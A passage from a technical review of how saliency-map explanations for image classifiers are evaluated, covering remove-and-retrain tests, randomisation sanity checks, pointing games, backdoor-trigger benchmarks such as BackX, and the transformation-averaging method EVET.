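An older remedy is to retrain the network on edited images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the highest-rated pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large fall suggests that the removed pixels were informative. Since the new network has seen many images with gaps, the gaps should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar.

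Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, two respected methods, did badly when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. With both, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs, and did not attempt ImageNet for that reason.

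The more serious objection is that ROAR measures the accuracy of networks other than the one being explained. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag. ROAR removes the tag, and the new network learns to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

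### Filling gaps from their neighbours: ROAD

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) avoid retraining by filling in the removed pixels less conspicuously. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. They call the test without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". With this fill, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, so the computationally intensive retraining step was largely unnecessary.

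But agreement between ROAD and ROAR doesn't show that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both tests are biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished map doesn't use the classifier, so it can't add information about what the classifier did, yet it improves the score. There were already signs of this bias in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored slightly better than a method with finer maps, and smoothing the finer maps closed the gap.

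The likely cause is that a network or an interpolation can recover a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a solid missing region. This bias may partly explain the higher ROAD score that Bhusal and colleagues measured on ImageNette after adding a smoothing block to their network.

### Removing patches without a fill

In a vision transformer, attention masking can hide selected patches without replacing their pixels, because it stops the other patch tokens from taking any information from the selected ones.

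Poolpol and colleagues compared this with three ordinary fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. Gradient attention rollout scales attention weights by the class gradient and combines them across layers. Grad-SAM also scales attention by gradients. Some of the deletion scores are below, and lower is better.

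| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The "black" fill was far darker than anything in the scans, and with it every method scored about the same as a random order. Attention masking separated the methods much more clearly. The same two methods led in all four columns, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the fill. In this experiment the fill mainly determined whether the test could detect a difference between methods.

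Poolpol and colleagues also found that the target class matters. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM maps for a single class is not a like-for-like comparison. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain last-layer attention at 0.407. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the results cover one network and one task.

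### The same output by a different route

Deletion and insertion measure only the network's output, even with a good fill. Zhang and McMillan asked whether an edited image can produce the right class while activating different internal features than the original photograph does.

Ensemble Quantile Optimization builds a saliency map to maximise the insertion score. It searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, then averages them. On ResNet-50 its insertion score was 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But its maps were fragmented and noisy, and its deletion score (0.207) was the worst in the comparison.

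To see how the network reached its answers, Zhang and McMillan took the original photograph and switched off feature maps in the last block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most. They stopped when the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those feature maps switched off:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting feature maps off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

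A map that relies on the same features as the photograph should lose much of its score when those features are switched off, giving a low ρ. The optimised maps had a ρ of 0.82, so they kept most of their score without the features that had supported the original decision. Grad-CAM had a ρ of 0.43, and the other established methods listed for ResNet-50 were between 0.38 and 0.46. Switching off the same number of random feature maps had almost no effect.

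In a second check, the optimisation started from an all-black image and still produced the requested class in 97.1% of cases. It used only patterns created by the masking, which are in effect adversarial examples.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any search step that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. The stricter version had an insertion score of 0.590 and a ρ of 0.42, and produced the requested class from a black image in only 0.1% of cases. Most of the optimised method's lead over Grad-CAM therefore depended on the alternative route.

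Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the measure ρ depends on the choice of layer and on switching features off completely, which puts the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, where they removed patch tokens instead, the unconstrained maps had a ratio of 0.453. Two established methods had slightly higher ratios, so the check did not single out the faulty maps there.

### Maps trained for the test

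Several recent methods explicitly optimise these scores, so a better score from one of them is weak evidence that it is more faithful.

Schinagl and colleagues train a network to draw maps for a fixed classifier, with the deletion score minus the insertion score as its loss. Both scores depend on ranking the regions, and a ranking has no useful gradient because it jumps when two values swap places. They therefore use a soft ranking, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. Once trained, the network produces a map in 0.016 seconds. On a vision transformer, it had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. Three further optimisation steps on the test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649.

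The closest competitor, TIS, removes patch tokens and measures the effect. It scored 0.142 and 0.638. It also had a smaller average drop than the new method (11.2% against 12.5%) and a larger increase in confidence, but the new method was not trained on either of these measures. Schinagl and colleagues do report gains on other measures, including ROAD, and those gains are better evidence than the scores they optimised.

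Schinagl and colleagues recognise the danger of exploiting the classifier's weaknesses. During training they rank grid regions rather than single pixels, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated bright spots. These precautions make fine adversarial patterns less likely, but ruling out the rerouting that Zhang and McMillan found would require a check such as ρ. Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion proxy measures.

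Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *BEE*, go further and choose a map separately for each test. BEE resembles Integrated Gradients but works on the network's internal layers. It draws eight reference values from a mixture of constants, blur, two kinds of noise and training images, and makes a map from each. It then keeps whichever map s scores highest:

$$m_{\text{BEE}}=\arg\max_{m}\ s(m)$$

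On ResNet-101, BEE's deletion score was 0.112 and Grad-CAM's was 0.140. The comparison is uneven because BEE's score comes from the best of eight attempts, while each other method had only one. The reference that most often gave the best map also depended on the test. It was uniform noise for deletion (51% of the time) and noise centred on the image for insertion (41%). Barkan and colleagues treat this as a reason to adapt the explanation to the test, but how the network processed the photograph cannot depend on a test run afterwards.

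*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses ten tests at once. It generates maps with 14 existing methods, discards maps that do poorly on any test, and trains a network to imitate the rest. The training also rewards maps whose summed values over a region correlate with the effect of removing that region. On the same ten tests, with ResNet-50 and ImageNet, DeepFaith had an average rank of 3.3 among 15 methods, followed by relevance propagation with 4.5.

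Guo and colleagues prove that a single map can be optimal on all ten tests, but their proof assumes that some map's regional totals match the effects of removal as well as possible for every collection of regions. No such map exists for the toy bird. Removing one wing has less effect than removing the beak, so a wing must have a lower value than the beak. But removing both wings has more effect than removing one wing and the beak, so the second wing must have a higher value than the beak. Whenever an image has parts that are redundant to the classifier, like these wings, improving a map on one test can make it worse on another.

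DeepFaith also explains new images without querying the classifier. If the classifier relies on something unusual in one photograph, such as a tag that was rare in the explainer's training data, the explainer will probably still produce the map it learned for more typical images.

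## Checks with a known right answer: randomised weights, grids and planted features

Masking tests have no correct ranking to compare a saliency map with, so a surprising score may come from the map, the fill used for masked pixels or the network. In other tests, researchers know part of the right answer in advance because they have destroyed what the classifier learned, cut the connection between a region and the class score, or trained the classifier to react to a feature they planted.

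### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of whether a map depends on the trained network at all. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map with the original after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

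The tests ran in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also covered smaller networks trained on images of clothing and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | outline of the object stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
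| Guided backpropagation | no change | some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same with random weights.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. When absolute values were used, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation were similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient multiply by the pixel values, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. A person who sees only the bright pixels could therefore mistake a map of an untrained network for a real explanation.

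Guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues show how a network can produce outlines without training. Take a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w across a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

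where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge their states differ, and the gradient changes. Even random filters will therefore draw outlines.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can also stay the same because the picture leaves little choice. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so even a map for an untrained network may mark the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore argue that the task biases the result. They propose to measure the effect of training on a map S over several tasks:

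$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test is the special case where all the tasks are ordinary, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed less ordinary tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect them. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both.

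The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network highlighted both pictures.

The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network learned. These examples don't make the method much more useful for ordinary photographs. If a photograph shows one object in the centre and the map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, a reader can learn very little about the trained network from the map.

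Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is very low, and the test counts low similarity as a good result. A noisy method will score well whether or not it depends on the network. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from this.

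Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, that part can't affect the score before or after randomisation, and a faithful map should leave it dark both times. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest, relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish but not the grass or the lake.

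Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay important too. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every output in one group is ten times as large as every output in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals past each block unchanged. Randomising a single layer of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

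Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-rated patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation do badly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients under occlusion. This comparison is weaker evidence than the argument about noise, because the occlusion result depends on what replaces the patches, as they acknowledge, and several of them had helped to develop relevance propagation. They still accept that a map should change when the weights change, but they advise using the randomisation test only for a yes or no answer, not to rank the methods that pass.

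Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that less of the noise is counted as change. This made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

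The second version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map e into bins, measures how evenly they are spread, and checks whether the spread increases when all the weights are random:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the map's values in bin i, and ê is the map for the randomised network. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, which reverses the original ranking. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

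This measure has a flaw too, because it ignores where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the horse to the copyright tag without changing its brightness, the score would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of all three versions from 0 to 1 by checking whether results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original version did not score highest in any of 16 comparisons. But the best score in each comparison was only between 0.55 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

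All the methods they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, including guided backpropagation, so the test rejected none of them when used as Binder and colleagues recommend. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map of fresh random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer's maps changed a lot after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees", but noise maps would have changed just as much.

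### Whether the map depends on the class

A map can depend on the weights and still look the same for every class. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, test for this by making two maps of the same image, one for the network's first choice of class and one for its second. They take the k highest-rated pixels of each map (the top 5%) and compute the share that the two have in common:

$$F=\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E')\,|}{k}$$

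A method passes if its median overlap is below 50% by a statistically significant margin. They tested five existing class activation methods on four networks, using images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. These are the ImageNet results, with DenseNet tested at two layers. CASE is their own method.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
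|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Williamson and colleagues think DenseNet separates classes unusually well, because fewer than 20 feature maps in its last convolution are active for a typical class, compared with hundreds in the other networks. But each convolution in a DenseNet adds only a few feature maps to those from earlier layers, so the last one supplies a small part of what the classification layer receives. The final normalisation layer contains all of it, and four of the five existing methods failed there. The passes at the last convolution are therefore weak evidence about the classifier as a whole.

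A faithful method can also fail this test. At the end of a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, which divides the logit exactly among the grid cells. If the maps for two classes overlap, both logits depend on the same cells. We should expect this when the top two classes are similar birds, such as the water ouzel and oystercatcher in one of the paper's examples. Two random maps, however, would share only about 5% of their top pixels, so they would pass easily.

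CASE changes Grad-CAM by removing what the target class has in common with the classes that the network most often confuses it with. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for the target class at the last convolutional layer and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the confusable classes, it uses

$$\gamma_u^{\perp}=\gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

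Subtracting the shared part should lower the overlap almost by construction, so CASE's repeated passes are unsurprising. CASE had no clear advantage when Williamson and colleagues removed the highest-rated pixels and measured the fall in class probability. The fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.206 for Score-CAM on ConvNeXt, and 0.132 for CASE and 0.154 for LayerCAM on VGG. A CASE map leaves out, by design, evidence that similar classes share, so it is better at answering "why this bird and not that one?" than "why a bird?"

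### Pointing games

Location tests check whether a map marks the right place. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the box or outline that somebody drew around the object, and the result is the share of hits. The energy-based pointing game, from the Score-CAM paper, uses the whole map M:

$$\text{energy score}=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{box}}M(p)}{\sum_{p}M(p)}$$

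The energy score is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's box. If 60% is on a horse and 40% on a copyright tag, the score for the horse is 0.6. The ordinary pointing game counts a full hit if the brightest pixel is on the horse. A uniform map's energy score equals the box's share of the image, so high scores are easier to get for large objects.

Both versions assume that the classifier used the object, so they would reward a map that marked the horse when the classifier had relied on the copyright tag. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) make the same objection in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, since neural networks also use the context around an object. Agreement with an outline is evidence of faithfulness only if something else has shown that the classifier relies on what is inside the outline. Even then, the test is coarse, because if the classifier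 uses only the horse's head, a map spread over the whole animal scores as well as a map of the head.

### Grids with disconnected cells

Joining several photographs into a grid removes the need for hand-drawn boxes. In the grid pointing game, each photograph shows a different class, and the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photograph of the target class:

$$\text{grid score}=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{target}}\max(0,M(p))}{\sum_{p}\max(0,M(p))}$$

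M(p) is again the map's value at pixel p, and negative values count as 0. On a 2 × 2 grid, a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% probability, which makes it less likely, but not impossible, that one photograph in a grid supports another's class. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's breed, so a map that marked both dogs may have been correct.

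They therefore rebuilt the network so that the right answer is certain. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification stage, so its pixels can't affect the score computed from another photograph. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark every example of a class whether or not the network used it. In a milder version called DiPart, only the classification stages are separate, so features can still leak across the borders between photographs.

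The first experiments used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended them to larger networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. In one DiFull grid, Grad-CAM marked a butterfly in the bottom right corner that had no connection to the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same fault with their disconnected strip. If the grid's two butterflies activated the feature maps equally and the other photographs did not activate them at all, Grad-CAM would score 0.5.

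DiFull is good at catching maps that credit pixels disconnected from the output being explained, but a perfect score is easy to get. The output's gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero, so the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients can't give that pixel any credit. A map with a single bright pixel, placed at random inside the right photograph, would also score 1, because the test doesn't measure whether the ranking within the photograph is correct.

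Rao and colleagues point out that most comparisons also apply the methods at different layers. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, while gradient methods explain the whole network back to the pixels, which is much harder. When the team applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them practically disappeared. Part of the apparent advantage of one formula over another therefore comes from the choice of layer.

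Smoothing the Integrated Gradients maps significantly improved their location scores, but the size of the improvement depended on the network's architecture. Relevance propagation could score higher than every other method in the extended tests, but only when its rules were carefully chosen. Both results are reasons not to treat a method's score on one network as a property of the method.

To see how typical individual maps are, they sorted each method's maps by score and averaged them in groups. For most methods, the maps were consistent across the large middle range, but the best and worst few percent looked very different. A paper that shows only a handful of maps can therefore make almost any method look good or bad.

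### Removing a part of a synthetic bird

A grid can show which photograph matters but not which part of it. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, lets researchers test individual parts using computer-generated birds. Its 50 classes differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and researchers can generate the same scene again with one part missing. The software draws whatever is behind the missing part, so there is no hole to fill. The fall in the class score estimates the part's importance, which researchers can compare with the importance an explanation gives it. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method this way.

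Removing a part cleanly avoids the problem of what to fill the gap with, but the measured importance still depends on what counts as a part, much as an occlusion map depends on the size of the square. The toy bird's wings are its most important part if they are removed together, but neither has any measured importance if they are removed one at a time, because the remaining wing makes the missing one redundant.

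### Planted features and triggers

Adding a tag to all the horse photographs doesn't prove that a classifier uses the tag, since it could still recognise the horses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by changing the labels as well. Suppose each image is randomly given one of two labels, and a watermark is added only to images with the first label. A classifier that ignores the watermark can't be right more than half the time on new images, so one that is nearly always right must be using it. Using tests of this kind, the researchers found several deficiencies in saliency maps.

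Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used a backdoor attack, a technique from computer security. They added a pattern, called the trigger, to a tenth of the training images and labelled all of those images as one chosen class. A network trained this way learns to pick that class when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves almost normally. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 trained with a half-transparent trigger classified 71.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary network. With the trigger added, it picked the chosen class 99.8% of the time.

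The researchers have a clean copy of every image, so they can test a map without an artificial fill. If x is the clean image, x̃ the image with the trigger, and S a mask of the map's highest-rated pixels, they restore those pixels from the clean copy:

$$\hat x=\tilde x\odot(1-S)+x\odot S$$

If the map highlighted the trigger, the network should stop predicting the planted class. The BackX benchmark records how often the network still predicts that class and what share of the trigger's pixels the map highlighted. It also measures how far the logits of the planted class and the true class return to their original values. Checking both logits helps catch adversarial edits, which may lower the planted class's logit without restoring the true class's.

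Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a traffic-sign dataset. Pixel-level methods generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a related method that also counts the gradients of the network's biases. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients and related methods did best on traffic signs. SmoothGrad and AGI, a path method that starts from adversarial examples, were best at finding the trigger. Grad-CAM improved on every dataset when combined with a pixel-level gradient map.

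Every method was better at lowering the planted class's logit than at restoring the true class's logit. More visible triggers weren't easier to find. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the network needing less fine-tuning to learn them.

Yang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the benchmark for each family of methods, such as absolute values for gradient methods and signed values for path methods. The ranking therefore compares the methods under favourable conditions, and someone who uses the signed gradient shouldn't expect the same result. They also rate BackX at 3.5 out of 4 on criteria they set themselves, and earlier benchmarks at 2 to 3.

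The share of the trigger's pixels that a map finds is the less reliable of the main measures. A network may react to one corner of the trigger and ignore the rest, in which case a faithful map should mark only that corner. The test that restores pixels handles this case better because it checks the network's response, but it needs a trigger that is hard to disable. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their tests of a second kind of trigger, which is invisible and different for each image, because restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the trigger.

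### From planted features to natural ones

A planted feature can be much easier to find than a natural one. Suppose a network has learned to use a copyright tag t in addition to the parts of the toy bird:

$$s=3\min(1,a+b)+c+5t$$

For a full picture with the tag, the gradient for wing a, wing b, beak and tag is (0, 0, 1, 5). Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives (1.5, 1.5, 1, 5). Both rank the tag first, so they get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only the tag, even though they give the wings different scores. The tag is easy to find because its effect is large, doesn't depend on the other features and never saturates.

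If either half of the tag were enough, the last term would be 5 min(1, t₁ + t₂), and the gradient would be zero for both halves. So the result of a planted-feature test depends on how the network learned the feature, which researchers rarely know. Different methods came first on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so there is little reason to expect rankings from planted tasks to hold for features such as fur, wings or tumours.

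Planting a feature may also change the network in other ways. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have found differences in the hidden layers of networks with backdoors. They consider such networks suitable for testing explanations of the output, but leave the effect of these differences to future work. The differences could matter most for class activation maps, which are built from a hidden layer.

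Failing one of these tests is better evidence of how a method behaves on ordinary images than passing one. A method that highlights a photograph disconnected from the output, or misses a feature that determines the class, has made a definite error, and it can make the same error on an ordinary image. Passing is most informative about shortcuts that resemble the planted feature. A method that reliably finds stamps and triggers is a reasonable choice for finding copyright tags, logos or text printed on X-rays, but its success on these tests is little evidence that it can explain how a network recognises a horse.

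## EVET: averaging an explanation over transformed copies of the image

A good classifier still recognizes a horse when the photograph is mirrored or tilted by ten degrees, but its saliency maps often change much more than its answer does. *EVET* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2021) generates explanations for several transformed copies of a photograph and keeps what they have in common, on the assumption that a region is more important if it appears repeatedly. The name comes from "enhancing visual explanations using image transformations". EVET works with any existing saliency method without changing it.

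### From seven copies to one map

Let J(x) be the map that the chosen method gives for image x, with values between 0 and 1. EVET has five steps:

1. Make seven transformed copies of the image: a horizontal flip, a version scaled by 0.9, one rotated by 10° and one sheared by 0.2, and then the last three again after a flip.
2. Explain each copy, and undo the transformation on the resulting map so that it lines up with the original image.
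3. Use each map as a mask on the original image, with black as the fill, and record the probability of the target class. Drop a map if this probability is no more than 99% of what the original image's own map achieves.
4. Average the remaining maps, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Push pixels on which the maps agree towards 0 or 1, then rescale the whole map to run from 0 to 1.

If $T_i$ is a transformation, $f_k$ the probability of class k and $x_d$ the fill, the maps, the masked image and the weighted average are

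$$M_i=T_i^{-1}\big(J(T_i(x))\big),\qquad \Phi(x,M)=x\odot M+x_d\odot(1-M),\qquad \hat M=\frac{\sum_i f_k(\Phi(x,M_i))\,M_i}{\sum_i f_k(\Phi(x,M_i))}$$

The last step uses σ, the standard deviation of the maps at each pixel divided by the largest value it could take, and a boost α:

$$\tilde M=\mathrm{clip}\big(\hat M+\alpha(\hat M-0.5),\,0,\,1\big),\qquad M^*=\sigma\hat M+(1-\sigma)\tilde M$$

A pixel with a weighted mean of 0.8, a spread of 0.1 and a boost of 0.5 has a boosted value of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95, and the result before rescaling is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.935. A pixel with a mean of 0.3 and the same spread and boost falls to 0.21. So the step adds contrast, and adds more where the maps agree. Disagreement makes the increase for a bright pixel smaller but doesn't darken the pixel. With a spread of 0.6, the first pixel would still rise from 0.8 to 0.86.

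SmoothGrad also averages over altered copies, but it uses random noise, leaves every object where it is and gives all copies equal weight.

### Results from 2021

Oh and colleagues tested EVET with four saliency methods, using VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50 on the PASCAL VOC and COCO collections. The table shows average drop, where lower is better, and the energy-based pointing game, where higher is better. They scored the pointing game against object outlines rather than bounding boxes. "Score-CAM" in the table refers to a faster variant that uses only the feature maps with large variance.

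| Method | Average drop, ImageNet | With EVET | Energy on the object, VOC | With EVET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.6% | 30.0% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 27.8% | 20.4% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 26.2% | 18.2% | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| Score-CAM | 19.0% | 14.4% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

On COCO, the energy on the object rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for every method.

Score-CAM was the leading class activation method at the time, and Oh and colleagues presented EVET partly as a faster way to match it. Grad-CAM with EVET took 0.124 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while the original Score-CAM took 2.045. When they masked photographs with each method's map, Grad-CAM with EVET kept a higher class probability than Score-CAM on 50.4% of them, compared with 37.6% for plain Grad-CAM. Results on VOC were mixed. EVET narrowed Grad-CAM's average gap to Score-CAM from 0.064 to 0.019, but the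 share of photographs on which Grad-CAM did better fell from 49.0% to 47.8%. EVET's speed matters less now that newer methods such as ReciproCAM are also much faster than Score-CAM.

### The weights and the test use the same score

In step 3, EVET scores every candidate map on the same kind of masked photograph that average drop uses, then discards the maps that score badly and gives more weight to those that score well. EVET therefore partly selects for a better average drop, as BEE does by picking the best of eight maps for each test. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because EVET doesn't score the final averaged map before returning it, but it does mean that an improvement is only weak evidence that the map has become more faithful.

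Averaging can also make a map broader. Suppose a preservation search on the toy bird marks wing a, and the same search on the flipped copy gives a map that marks wing b after EVET flips it back. Each wing alone keeps a score of 3, so the two maps get equal weight. The average is 0.5 for each wing and 0 for the beak, which rescales to 1, 1 and 0. The new map covers twice the area of either original and no longer shows that one wing was enough.

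Poppi and colleagues showed with Fake-CAM that broader maps usually have a smaller average drop, and Oh and colleagues describe their maps as covering more of the target object. Their other two faithfulness measures, increase in confidence and win rate, are calculated from the same masked photograph, so neither would distinguish a better map from one that was only wider.

The localisation results are some evidence against that explanation. If EVET had brightened the maps evenly, the share of energy on the object would have moved towards the object's share of the photograph, which is probably well below Grad-CAM's 47.5%. The share of energy rose instead, so most of the extra brightness must have been on the objects. But this shows only that the maps became more plausible. A more convincing test of faithfulness would compare EVET's maps with single maps of the same total brightness, using a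 fill that EVET had not used to choose its weights.

EVET also can't correct an error that the underlying method makes on every copy. A flip swaps the toy bird's wings, but the gradient is (0, 0, 1) before and after, so EVET returns the same map, with the wings still at zero. A horizontal flip also leaves the bottom of a photograph at the bottom, so Grad-CAM would still highlight the disconnected strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network.

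### When a map should follow the image

EVET relies on the idea that a saliency map should move with the image, a property called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define a score for it:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathrm{sim}\big(e(gx),\;g\,e(x)\big)$$

Here e is the explanation, G is a group of |G| transformations, such as shifts, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that differ at most in overall brightness. A score for invariance compares e(gx) with e(x) instead, which suits explanations that have no position, such as a list of the concepts in a picture.

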